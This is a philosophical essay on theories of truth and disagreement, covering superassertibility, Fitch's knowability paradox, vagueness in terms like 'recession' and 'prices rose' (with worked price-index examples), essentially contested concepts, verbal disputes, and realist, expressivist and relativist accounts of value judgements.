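Many tests can give the wrong answer even when nobody makes a mistake. If a government assigns stimulus money to regions at random, the regions that were about to recover anyway could by chance all end up in the group that got nothing. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that Wright's account ignores the fact that many of our tests are not "sure fire" even under ideal conditions.

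Philip Pettit had similarly argued that however many tosses suggest a coin is fair, a freak run of heads could always follow and remove the warrant for saying so. Wright replied that this possibility is not a problem, because "the coin is fair" is superassertible as long as some series of tosses supports it and further tosses would not in fact overturn that support. He also admits in a footnote to the 2000 paper that if human judgement can fail at random even in the best conditions, definitions like Peirce's must be made statistical, so that the truth is what ideal judges would mostly believe.

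People can keep tossing a coin, but the recession of 2009 happened once, and the evidence about it could run out while still supporting the wrong answer. The careful economist underestimated the spillovers between states and concluded that the act did nothing. If no obtainable evidence would ever reveal her error, her conclusion is superassertible, meaning that it would stay justified however much more people learned. If truth is superassertibility, she is then right, and the voter who guessed that the act worked is wrong. A realist will object that the example began by supposing that the act lowered unemployment by half a point. A defender of superassertibility has to reply that nobody can suppose this while also supposing that no obtainable evidence would reveal her error. For a question with as little evidence as this one, that is a good reason to prefer the realist's account.

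Edwards revises superassertibility to allow for fallible tests. But he argues that if truth for probability statements is superassertibility in this revised sense, no theory that ties their meaning to evidence can be compositional in Dummett's sense, which roughly means explaining what a complex sentence means through the meanings of its parts. Smith (2007) objects to an earlier step in the case for the original version. Wright needs to show that "it is superassertible that P if and only if P" can hold, just as "it is true that P if and only if P" does. Smith argues that Wright's proof relies on an implausible premise and, even with that premise, is invalid in the intuitionistic logic that Wright has reason to adopt.

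### Fitch's proof

A short proof threatens any theory that implies people could know every truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces it to an anonymous referee's report that the logician Frederic Fitch received in 1945. Fitch published the result in 1963, in a paper about value. In 2005, researchers discovered that the referee was Alonzo Church.

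The proof starts from the knowability principle, which is that if something is true, it is possible for someone at some time to know it. In the notation below, Kp means that someone at some time knows that p, ◇ means "it is possible that", □ means "it is necessary that", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". For example, let p be the statement that an even number of people applied for jobs in the United States on December 1, 2010, and suppose that p is true but nobody ever counts the applicants.

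1. p ∧ ¬Kp. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it.
2. (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). By the knowability principle, if the whole of line 1 is true, someone could know the whole of it.
3. ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). So someone could know it.
4. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Now suppose that someone does know it.
5. Kp ∧ K¬Kp. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So someone knows that p, and also knows that nobody ever knows that p.
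6. Kp ∧ ¬Kp. People can know only what is true, so the second part of line 5 means that nobody ever knows that p. But someone does.
7. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 4 has led to a contradiction, so it is false.
8. □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 7 rests only on logic and the two principles about knowledge, and whatever we can prove in that way is necessarily so.
9. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). If something is necessarily not so, it is not possible. So nobody could know the whole of line 1, which contradicts line 3.
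10. ¬∃p(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 1 must therefore be false whatever p is. There is no truth that nobody ever knows.
11. ∀p(p → Kp). So if anything is true, someone at some time knows it.

Nobody believes line 11, but anyone who thinks that every truth is knowable seems to have to accept it or find a mistake in the proof.

Peirce's and Putnam's definitions do not strictly imply the knowability principle, because the conditions they describe may be impossible to reach. The example still causes trouble for Putnam, because nobody in good conditions could rationally believe both that the number of applicants was even and that nobody will ever rationally believe it was. His definition therefore rules out truths of that form, though there must be a great many.

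Timothy Williamson used the same reasoning against superassertibility. Suppose that truth and superassertibility coincide in some subject, and take the statement "q, and no one ever has warrant for q". It cannot be superassertible, because a warrant for the whole would include a warrant for q, so it is not true. It follows by classical logic that if q is true, someone at some time has warrant for it. The same would hold for every truth in the subject, which, again, nobody believes.

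In his part of Moser, Ingram and colleagues (1994), *Critical notices*, Wright replied that someone outside the group covered by "no one" could have warrant both for q and for the group's permanent ignorance of it. This is little help if "no one" covers everybody who ever lives. He also objected that the last step needs classical logic, which he thinks we should give up wherever truth depends on evidence and some questions may be undecidable. Finally, he had offered superassertibility only for subjects in which every truth is knowable. A statement about who has warrant for a moral claim need not be a moral claim, so the argument may not apply to ethics. By the same reasoning, it may not apply to the unemployment claim, which is not about anyone's warrant. But to use superassertibility there, one would first have to show that every truth about the effects of economic policy is knowable, which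 is the point in dispute.

### Changing the logic or restricting the principle

An intuitionist can accept Fitch's proof up to line 10 and reject line 11. Line 10 rules out p being true while nobody ever knows it. From this and p, she can infer that it is not the case that nobody ever knows p. In classical logic it follows that someone does know p, but intuitionists do not allow two negations to cancel. She can still admit that people are ignorant if she says "not every truth is known" without saying that some particular truth is unknown.

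This creates a serious problem for claims that nobody can settle. Line 10 also implies, even in intuitionistic logic, that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. So if nobody ever knows that the act lowered unemployment, then it did not. And if nobody ever knows that it did not, then it is not the case that it did not. These conclusions contradict each other, so the intuitionist has to deny that the question will stay undecided forever. She can say at most that not every statement gets decided, but she cannot say of the unemployment claim, or of any other particular claim, that nobody will ever know either way.

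Dummett willingly accepted such consequences. But the fact that nobody ever knows a claim about the economy to be true seems no reason to think it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers generally find intuitionistic logic unsatisfying as a complete answer to the paradox.

Neil Tennant restricts the knowability principle to truths he calls Cartesian. A statement is Cartesian if no contradiction follows from supposing that someone knows it. "The number of applicants was even" meets this condition, but "The number was even, and nobody ever knows it" does not, as lines 4 to 6 show, so Tennant can reject line 2. Dummett later proposed a stricter limit, which applied the principle directly only to "basic" statements and so also excluded many compound statements that people can plainly know.

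Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig complained that Tennant's restriction is ad hoc, because the only reason to adopt it is to escape the paradox. Tennant replied that philosophers often restrict principles this way, and that the restricted version is the one worth arguing about. The proof shows that some truths are unknowable for purely logical reasons, whereas realists and their opponents disagree about whether a truth can be unknowable because of its subject matter. *Paradox Lost* (2004) also defends the restriction as principled, and suggests that the real dispute may be over whether any claim that is knowable at all is knowable to creatures like us. Kvanvig was not persuaded, and in *Restriction strategies for knowability* he calls this increasingly common kind of reply to the paradox a "non-starter".

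There is also some doubt that the restriction works. Williamson takes p to be the statement that there is a fragment of Roman pottery at a certain spot, and n to be the number of books actually on his desk. He considers the statement "p, and if anyone ever knows p, n is even".

Suppose p is true but nobody ever knows it, and let n be a particular number. Then the statement "p is true, and if anyone ever knows p, n is even" is true, because p is true and the "if" clause is false. Williamson holds that this statement is Cartesian, so someone could know it. Anyone who knew it would also know p, so n would be even in that situation. Since a given number cannot be even in one situation and odd in another, n is even. But the same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd.

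Tennant answers that if n is 13, then knowing the version with "even" would imply that 13 is even. This contradicts arithmetic, so that version is not Cartesian. The answer succeeds if arithmetic counts as part of logic here.

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno produced another version, which assumes that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that whatever can be known is true. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it. By the restricted principle, someone could know p, and so, by the first assumption, could know that someone knows p. By the second assumption, someone does know p, which contradicts the supposition. Tennant's restriction does not block this argument, but a defender could reject either assumption. People often seem to know things without knowing that they know them, which counts against the first.

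### What the proof leaves open

If Fitch's proof is sound and there is at least one truth that nobody ever knows, then some truths are unknowable. The unknowable truths it produces all have the form "P, and no one ever knows it". P itself can be quite easy to find out. For example, someone could have counted the job applications on December 1, 2010, and learned whether the number was even, but that would have made it false that no one ever knows this.

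So the proof does not show that the unemployment claim is unknowable, let alone that it is true or false. Suppose the act did lower unemployment and nobody ever knows it. Then nobody could know the longer statement "the act lowered unemployment, and nobody ever knows that it did", but the proof does not rule out knowing that the act lowered unemployment. Someone who thinks there is no fact about what unemployment would have been without the act can still accept all eleven lines as a refutation of the knowability principle, because the job applications provide the unknown truth that line 1 needs.

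## Vague and contested terms

Vagueness can make it unclear whether an example supplies the unknown truth that Fitch's proof requires. The number of people who applied for jobs on December 1, 2010 seemed to supply one, because it had to be either even or odd. Suppose, though, that one woman filled in an application that evening and sent it as the clock struck midnight, and that the number is even if she applied on December 1 and odd if she didn't. We could know everything she did and still be unsure whether the number is even or odd, because the way people use the phrase "applied on December 1" doesn't determine whether to count her.

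A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that a better test would decide from cases that no inquiry could. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. If he is still borderline after every possible test, the uncertainty comes from the concept of obesity. To isolate the second kind of case, the philosopher Kit Fine stipulated that a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. No amount of mathematical study could determine whether 14 is nice.

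### When the recession ended

The word "recession" is vague in several ways. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The bureau's dating committee has no fixed rule for weighing jobs, incomes, spending and output, and it lets an extreme result on depth, spread or duration partly make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 decline lasted only two months, but the committee called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

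Journalists often use a sharper rule, which defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). By that rule there was no American recession in 2001, but the committee says there was. The committee that dates recessions for the euro area does not follow the rule either. EABCN's *How does the Committee Define a Business Cycle?* explains that the euro area committee counts early 1980 to late 1982 as one recession, although GDP grew in some of those quarters.

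People can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the United States was in a recession in October 2009. The committee that dates American recessions decided in September 2010 that this one had ended in June 2009, so by its dates the economy was already expanding. But payrolls kept shrinking until early 2010, and someone who thinks of a recession as a time when jobs are disappearing will say that the country was still in one. Someone who thinks of it as a time when the economy has not recovered can point out that payrolls did not pass their earlier peak until May 2014.

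Disputes about recessions can also be about the figures themselves. Equitable Growth's *Is the U.S. economy in a recession* (2022) notes that the data available in 2008 did not show two consecutive quarters of decline, but later revisions did. The revisions changed what people knew about the economy, but they didn't help anyone decide whether to use the two-quarter rule.

### Did prices rise?

The claim that prices rose sounds more exact, but it has the same problem. Suppose a shopper buys only two goods:

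| | Price of A | Price of B | Units of A bought | Units of B bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Second year | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 10 |

One price doubled and the other halved, so the overall change depends on how much weight each good gets. A price index answers this by choosing a basket of goods and comparing what it costs in the two years. The Laspeyres index uses the basket from the first year. If p<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> are a good's price and quantity in the first year, p<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the same for the second, and Σ means adding up over all the goods, the index is

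Σp<sub>1</sub>q<sub>0</sub> / Σp<sub>0</sub>q<sub>0</sub> = (2 × 10 + 0.50 × 2) / (1 × 10 + 1 × 2) = 21/12 = 1.75.

So prices rose by 75%. The Paasche index uses the basket from the second year:

Σp<sub>1</sub>q<sub>1</sub> / Σp<sub>0</sub>q<sub>1</sub> = (2 × 2 + 0.50 × 10) / (1 × 2 + 1 × 10) = 9/12 = 0.75.

So prices fell by 25%. *Basic Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2020) calls the two formulas "equally plausible". The Laspeyres index is normally higher, because people tend to buy less of whatever has become relatively expensive.

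The choice of index also affects how much the shopper's consumption seems to have changed. Her spending fell from 12 to 9, a ratio of 0.75, and economists divide this ratio by the price index to find the change in quantity. The result is 0.43 with the Laspeyres index, a 57% fall in consumption, and 1 with the Paasche index, which means no change.

Economists have proposed several compromises. The Fisher index multiplies the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes and takes the square root, which gives √(1.75 × 0.75) ≈ 1.146, a rise of 14.6%. The Marshall-Edgeworth index instead uses the ordinary average of the two baskets, six units of each good, and the Walsh index uses the geometric average, about 4.5 units of each. Both give a rise of 25%.

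Economists choose among formulas by testing whether they give sensible results. One test is that swapping the two years should turn the index into its reciprocal, so that if prices doubled going forward, they halve going back. The Laspeyres index fails badly here. It puts the second year's prices 75% above the first's when the first year is the base, but the first year's prices a third above the second's when the second year is the base. Diewert reports that the Fisher index is the only evenly weighted average of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes that passes, provided that the average scales up when they do. The Walsh index also passes, and it stays the same if the shopper buys proportionally more of everything in the second year. Yet the Fisher index puts the price rise at 14.6%, while the Walsh index puts it at 25%.

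With ordinary data the Fisher and Walsh indexes are usually close, and the purpose of the index can matter more than the choice between them. An employer who wants to pay the shopper enough to keep buying her old basket needs the Laspeyres index, and has little reason to care what happens when the years are swapped. The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1888 that there are "as many kinds of average as there are purposes", and blamed this for much pointless controversy. A compromise index gives a statistical agency one number to publish, but it does not show which basket people had in mind when they said prices rose.

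The main American consumer price index uses a Laspeyres-type formula. Church (2021), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains that the bureau added a "chained" index in 2002 because of concern that the main one ignores how people switch between goods. A Congressional Research Service report, *The Chained Consumer Price Index*, found that the two indexes differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in most of the early years. With a gap that small, both indexes would show that prices rose in a year of 3% inflation, but if the main index rose by only 0.2%, the chained index could show that prices fell.

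### True on every sharpening

Fine (1975) proposed in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every sharpening, meaning every admissible way of making it completely precise. It is false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. This view is known as supervaluationism.

We can treat each basket as a sharpening of "prices rose", meaning one way of making it precise. The index rises if the basket has more than one unit of A for every two of B, and falls if it has less. The shopper's first basket has five units of A for each unit of B, and her second has one unit of A for every five of B. The index therefore rises on the first basket and falls on the second, so "prices rose" is indeterminate. "Prices tripled" is false on every basket, because neither price more than doubled and so no basket's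 cost did either.

Combinations of indeterminate claims can be definitely true or false. "Prices rose and prices fell" is false on every sharpening, although each half is indeterminate. Fine used this kind of case against theories on which "indeterminate" is a third truth value and a sentence's value depends only on the values of its parts. "Prices rose and prices rose" also has two indeterminate parts, but it repeats a single claim, so it must be indeterminate. On these theories, both sentences would have the same value.

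Supervaluationism has an odd result. On every way of making "recession" precise, the recession that began in 2007 had a last month, so it is true that there was a last month. But it may not be true of any particular month that the recession ended then. Critics suspect that supervaluationists are claiming there is a sharp boundary and then withdrawing the claim.

Supervaluationism also conflicts with the equivalence schema, "it is true that P if and only if P". Supervaluationists accept that the shopper's prices either rose or did not. By the schema, it follows that either it is true that they rose or it is true that they did not. Supervaluationists reject that conclusion, so they cannot apply the schema to truth as they define it. This affects the definition of being right that relies on the schema, because a supervaluationist would say that someone who believes the shopper's prices rose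 is neither right nor wrong.

Another objection to supervaluationism is that a sentence with several possible meanings must have one of them before it can be true, even if it would be true on each. This is less of a problem in practice for prices than for a word like "child", because a speaker can explain that she meant last year's basket without changing the ordinary meaning of "prices rose". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Someone who doubts supervaluationism as a theory of truth can still use it to report which answers depend on the choice of meaning.

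### A boundary nobody can find

Timothy Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that in a borderline case the proposition is true or false "and we cannot know which". On this view, called epistemicism, a sharp line separates recessions from everything else, and October 2009 is on one side of it. Williamson can keep classical logic, the equivalence schema and the usual definition of being right, so one of two people who disagree about October 2009 is right, even if neither can ever find out who.

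Williamson explains our ignorance of where a vague term stops applying by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose a girl's childhood ends on a particular day. Someone who calls her a child on that day is right only by luck, because they would have said the same a day later and been wrong. The position of the line depends on how many people use the word "child", and Williamson thinks this makes it as unpredictable as the weather months ahead.

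Most philosophers find it hard to believe that our loose habits of using a word could fix such an exact line. Hartry Field argues that no one can rationally fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old, although the fear should make sense if the threshold exists. An epistemicist can reply that if I bet against each day being the last day of someone's childhood, and she does grow up, I must lose one of the bets. But a supervaluationist can agree that I lose one of them while denying that there is any particular bet that I lose.

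According to *What makes it a heap?* (Williamson 1996), some of the deepest resistance to epistemicism comes from the idea that people could work out every truth from truths in the precise language of natural science. Someone who holds this idea will think that if exact figures for October 2009 cannot show whether the country was in a recession, there is no answer. Epistemicists reject the idea, so objecting that nobody could find the line is not enough. A better objection is that nothing seems to determine where the line is. For the shopper's prices, ordinary usage would have to favour one basket over all the others, and economists who know the formulas well have found no sign that it does.

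### Words that people keep fighting over

Some terms stay in dispute even among people who know exactly how their opponents use them. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship with no points and no judges, in a game something like skittles. Each team has its own style. One relies on speed and another on direction, and the supporters of each sincerely believe that their team plays the game best. Gallie thought that "democracy", "art" and "social justice" work in much the same way. He called a concept essentially contested if it meets, at least roughly, seven conditions:

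1. It credits people with something valuable.
2. What it credits them with has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts differently.
4. What counts as success can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides accept the authority of an original example, which Gallie called an exemplar.
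7. It is plausible that the competition between them helps to keep up or develop what was good in the exemplar.

W. B. Gallie's "Essentially Contested Concepts" gives three descriptions of democracy that people rank differently: the power of a majority of citizens to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and active participation by citizens at all levels. In 1960, Swiss men elected the parliament and often voted directly on laws, but women could not vote in national elections until 1971. Someone impressed by the referendums may call the Switzerland of 1960 an unusually full democracy, while someone who puts equality first will say it was not yet a democracy.

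Gallie considered the objection that people who disagree about democracy are using one word for several concepts. In his analogy with bowling teams, one team may be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, so they only seem to be competing. He replied that the teams are playing the same game if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of the same exemplar. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many movements claim the French Revolution as their inspiration.

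This reply works better for skittles than for democracy. Gallie allowed that the democratic tradition might be several independent but sufficiently similar traditions, and people who learned a word from independent traditions could easily have learned different concepts. He also left open whether fighting over "democracy" improves anything or only inflames existing conflicts, so the seventh condition is in doubt as well.

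Gallie was more convincing about the arguments themselves. A wavering supporter may see one team play and realise that it excels at something he has always admired in the exemplar. This gives him a good reason to change sides, and supporters of other teams can recognise that the reason is good without changing sides themselves. So one side of an endless dispute can have the better case at a given moment, although Gallie thought that no general principle could decide which use of the word is best.

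### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. The two sides stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. Roughly, it is part of the original if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original claim too. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words; otherwise, it is almost always wholly verbal.

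One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to restate it without that word. In the summer of 2022, official figures showed American GDP falling for a second quarter in a row. Republicans said the country was in a recession, and the Biden administration said it was not. Without using the word "recession", both sides could accept the GDP figures and agree that employers were still adding jobs. If they disagreed about nothing else, they were arguing only about whether to call two consecutive quarters of falling GDP a recession. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, lists no peak in activity after February 2020, so by its dates there was no recession in 2022, but this shows only how its committee uses the word.

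Some of the people arguing probably did disagree about more than how to use the word. They may have disagreed about whether the decline in output was deep enough to spread to jobs and incomes, and they could have looked for evidence on that without using the word. A disagreement over whether everyone should follow the committee's definition would not pass the test, because it is still about how to use the word.

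Chalmers has a version of the test for disputes about what something is. Applied to Gallie's example, it gives the three things he described separate names, democracy<sub>1</sub>, democracy<sub>2</sub> and democracy<sub>3</sub>. Two people arguing about how democratic Switzerland was in 1960 may agree about how far it had each one. If they still disagree about whether equal access to office matters more than frequent referendums, they have a real dispute about what is valuable in politics. This accepts the objection that "democracy" covers several concepts, but keeps Gallie's point that the people who use the word are not just confused.

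The test can go wrong if banning a word leaves people with no way to state what they disagree about. Chalmers's example is a language whose only moral word is "good". He also accepts that verbal disputes can matter a great deal. Whether an act counts as "torture" can affect how a community responds to it, and a court may have to decide what a word in a contract means before it can say who broke the contract.

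The test also shows that epistemicism would help little in practice. Suppose Williamson is right that there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall. If two people know a man's height and still argue about whether he is tall, Chalmers says their dispute is verbal, so whichever of them is right is right only about where the word "tall" applies.

### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should first check whether the context fixes the meaning. If a wage contract names a particular price index, nobody needs to consider the others. Otherwise the evaluator should list the sharpenings that people could reasonably have in mind, judge the claim on each, and report which verdicts hold on all of them. For the shopper, the results look like this:

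| Claim | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher | Walsh | Verdict on these four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rose | True | False | True | True | Indeterminate |
| Prices rose by more than 20% | True | False | False | True | Indeterminate |
| Prices tripled | False | False | False | False | False |
| Prices changed by more than 10%, up or down | True | True | True | True | True |

The last row shows why the list of sharpenings matters. A basket that gives the second year three times the weight of the first has four units of A and eight of B. It costs 12 in both years, so on that sharpening prices did not change, and the claim becomes indeterminate. Leaving out a reasonable sharpening can make a claim look more certain than it is, and including far-fetched ones can make almost anything indeterminate. No exact rule determines which sharpenings are reasonable, so the report should include the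 list.

It also helps to explain what an indeterminate verdict depends on. "Prices rose if the basket has more than one unit of A for every two of B" is more useful to the shopper than "indeterminate". An evaluator could report that the recession was over in October 2009 by the NBER's dates, but that employment was still falling. Evaluative words such as "worth it" can also be made precise in different ways, and people may choose among them based on their values. If two analysts give opposite answers because they read the question differently, each could be right about the question as they read it.

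## Claims that contain a value judgement

Two people can read "worth its cost" the same way, agree about everything the stimulus act did, and still disagree about whether it was worth it. This is because the claim combines causal claims about jobs and output, forecasts of later taxes and spending, and a rule for weighing the gains against the losses. The Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets gave its economists a question that listed effects to count but no rule for weighing them, so economists with identical forecasts could have voted differently.

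Suppose economists all agreed that the act brought immediate benefits of $100 billion and a single cost of $150 billion twenty years later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that cost is equivalent to about $123 billion today, which is more than the benefits. At 3%, it is equivalent to about $83 billion, which is less. Economists can look up the interest rate at which the government borrows, but whether that is the right rate for weighing one generation's taxes against an earlier generation's jobs is a value judgement.

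### Who gains and who loses

The same problem arises when gains and losses fall on different people. Imagine a policy that affects only twenty households, in ways that everyone knows:

| | Ten richer households | Ten poorer households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each before | $100,000 | $20,000 | |
| Change for each | +$2,000 | −$1,000 | |
| Sum of changes in money | +$20,000 | −$10,000 | +$10,000 |
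| Sum of changes in the logarithm of income | +0.198 | −0.513 | −0.315 |

The policy passes if we add up the money but fails if we add up the changes in the natural logarithm of income, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes. Each richer household gains 2%, which counts as ln 1.02 ≈ 0.0198, and each poorer household loses 5%, or ln 0.95 ≈ −0.0513.

The logarithmic rule counts a dollar lost by a poorer household about five times as heavily as a dollar gained by a richer one. Since the gains are twice the losses, the policy also fails under any other rule that counts the poorer household's dollar more than twice as heavily.

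Ann, who adds up the money, points out that each richer household could give $1,000 to a poorer one and still be $1,000 ahead. Raj, who adds up the logarithms, answers that the policy does not require this, and that $1,000 matters more to a family with $20,000. Researchers could check part of Raj's answer by measuring how such a loss affects people's health or happiness. But even with perfect measurements, Ann and Raj could disagree about whether to count everyone's happiness equally or give extra weight to those who have least.

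### A correct rule, or none

Moral realists think that some weighing rules are correct and others are wrong, whatever anyone thinks of them. Their best evidence is the way people argue. Ann and Raj give each other reasons, and if one of them changes sides, he or she will probably say "I was wrong". The philosopher Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives a short proof that seems to support the realist:

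1. Ann believes that the policy is worth it, and Raj believes that it is not.
2. If it is worth it, what Raj believes is not true.
3. If it is not worth it, what Ann believes is not true.
4. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
5. So either Ann or Raj has made a mistake.

The same proof works for any disagreement. It implies that there are no faultless disagreements, in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel finds this hard to accept for matters of taste, such as whether sardines are tasty, and looks for a way to avoid this conclusion.

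Realists have trouble explaining what makes a rule correct and how anyone could tell that it is. Ann and Raj know every fact about the households, and we can suppose that both reason well. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that a realist can accept faultless disagreement in such cases if being at fault means forming a belief badly, not just having a false one. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, similarly defends Wright's earlier view that two people with the same information and standards can disagree without either judging badly, though only one of them is right.

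Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone could be fully informed, reason flawlessly and still reach a false belief. In the stimulus case this is easy to explain, because the evidence about a single recession can mislead even a careful economist. But Ann has all the evidence about the households, so the realist has to say that she has failed to notice something other than evidence.

Error theorists agree with realists that Ann and Raj each claim to have the correct rule, but think both are wrong because no rule is correct. J. L. Mackie, who gave the best-known defence of this view in 1977, argued that a moral fact would have to give people a reason to act regardless of what they wanted, and that nothing else we know of does this. He also thought that different ways of life explain moral disagreement better than the idea that some people perceive moral facts badly.

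On this view, Raj's careful judgement is no more true than a careless one, although a government still has to choose some rule. *Trivializing Cognitive Command* (Piazza, 2005) explains why Wright rejects the view. People make moral claims under shared standards, and some claims meet those standards. Anyone with warrant for a moral claim also has warrant for thinking it superassertible, meaning that its support would survive further information. Wright thinks moral truth may amount to no more than superassertibility. An error theorist can reply that shared standards may rest on a mistake, as the standards for identifying witches did.

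### Judgements as attitudes

Expressivists think that when Ann calls the policy worth it, she expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan to support it. On this view, neither she nor Raj is trying to describe a fact. Expressivism explains why value judgements are so closely connected with action. *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman* (MacFarlane 2016) reports the expressivist Allan Gibbard's complaint that realists leave a gap between deciding what one ought to do and settling what to do. If judging that one ought to do something simply is planning to do it, there is no gap. MacFarlane thinks this makes the connection too tight, because weak-willed people sometimes plan to do what they judge they ought not to do.

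Expressivists also have difficulty with disagreement. A. J. Ayer held that people who seem to disagree about value are really disagreeing about some related fact. That cannot be true of Ann and Raj, who agree on all the facts. Simon Blackburn's later version of expressivism allows people to negate value judgements and reason with them as they do with other statements, so Ann and Raj can contradict each other. But Kölbel shows that his own proof then works without the word "true". It needs only the principle that judging the policy to be worth it is a mistake if it is not.

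An expressivist could accept this conclusion and say that "Ann is mistaken" expresses a further attitude. But then nobody can say which of the two is mistaken without taking a side on the weights.

Wright rejects expressivism because he thinks people make assertions whenever their sentences have the right grammar and follow agreed standards of use. Barton, in *Warrant and Objectivity*, sees more promise in expressivism. If assertion requires only this much, then so does the belief that a sincere assertion expresses. Someone who thinks belief requires more can therefore reject Wright's account of assertion.

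### Truth from a perspective

Perhaps Ann means "worth it by my weights" and Raj means "not worth it by mine". Then both can be right, but they are no longer disagreeing. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, compares this kind of case to one person saying "My name is John" and another saying "My name is not John".

Relativists try to keep the disagreement. Kölbel proposes that a proposition can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. He replaces line 4 of the proof with the rule that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. Ann and Raj can then contradict each other without either making a mistake. This fits the way people talk about sardines, since nobody expects everyone to like them.

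Wright (2021) argues in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement* that relativists cannot show how two people can disagree without either being at fault. If Ann assesses Raj's belief from her own perspective, as MacFarlane's version of relativism requires, she has to call it false and so regard him as mistaken. If she assesses each belief from the perspective of the person who holds it, both are true, but then she and Raj disagree no more than someone in New York who says it is hot and someone in Scotland who says it is cool.

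Weighing rules also differ from taste in practice, because people can eat different food, but a country either passes a stimulus act or does not. MacFarlane takes no position on moral relativism, but he thinks his arguments about "tasty" do not carry over to moral terms, for which he finds the view that there are objective answers "much more defensible". He suggests that people might argue even where truth is relative because the discomfort of controversy pushes them to align their standards. This would explain budget debates, since a government needs one set of weights. But according to *disagreement relativism and doxastic revision*, faultless disagreement never gives either side a reason to revise its belief, whereas ordinary disagreement sometimes does. If Ann learned that most thoughtful people reject her rule, she might reasonably reconsider it.

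Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity*, asks what people would do differently if truth depended on who was assessing a claim. MacFarlane answers that they would take back different claims. As a boy he said fish sticks were delicious, and now he says they are not. He can let the old claim stand if its truth depends on his taste when he made it, but he has to take it back if its truth depends on his taste now, as the person assessing it.

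Wright replies that people also take back claims about objective matters when they get new evidence, so retraction alone does not show that truth is relative. MacFarlane answers in *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright* that if people thought tastiness was objective, they would hesitate to call food tasty when others whose judgement they respected disagreed, but they do not hesitate. Wright can explain this behaviour without relative truth. He thinks people call a pâté delicious when they enjoy it, and withdraw the claim if they learn, for example, that toothpaste had affected their sense of taste. In such subjects, calling someone's claim false need only record disagreement, without implying that anyone is at fault. MacFarlane says that his theory does more, because it gives rules for asserting and retracting both simple and complicated sentences.

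The experiments so far provide little support for relativism. Kneer tested more than 740 people in three experiments and found that ordinary English speakers don't use taste claims as MacFarlane predicts. Wyatt and Ulatowski (2024), in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, find two significant problems in MacFarlane's account of why retraction matters, and re-evaluate Kneer's results using their own framework. Relativism is therefore in doubt even for taste, where it seems most natural, so taste is a poor basis for extending it to claims about public spending.

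### Cognitive command

Wright's test of a subject's objectivity allows different accounts of different kinds of value. A subject exerts "cognitive command" if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it must involve a cognitive shortcoming, such as ignorance of evidence or a slip in reasoning, except when the disagreement comes from vague words or from people demanding different amounts of evidence. If two diners work out a 12% tip and get different amounts, at least one has made a mistake, but perhaps neither has if they disagree about whether the sushi was delicious.

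The unemployment claim probably passes the test. The careful economist got it wrong only because she did not know how large the spillovers between states were, and ignorance counts as a shortcoming. The household policy seems to fail, because Ann and Raj disagree even though they have all the evidence. A realist will say that one of them is ignorant of a moral fact, so the test cannot refute realism without an independent reason to think there is no such fact.

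Critics have argued that every subject in which truth depends on evidence passes the test trivially. Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek pointed out in 1996 that if every truth in a subject is knowable, then anyone who believes something false has missed something they could have known. Wright replied that this shows only that two people who disagree cannot both be free of fault. In intuitionistic logic, it does not follow that one of them is at fault.

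Piazza reaches the same result from a theory of meaning. Suppose understanding a claim means knowing what evidence would warrant asserting it. Then two people who understand a claim and read the same evidence correctly must agree about how well the evidence supports it, so if they disagree, one of them has misread the evidence or does not understand the claim. Piazza says Wright's logical reply does not work against this argument. But the argument shows at most that the two people cannot both be free of shortcomings, and in intuitionistic logic it does not follow that one or the other has a shortcoming.

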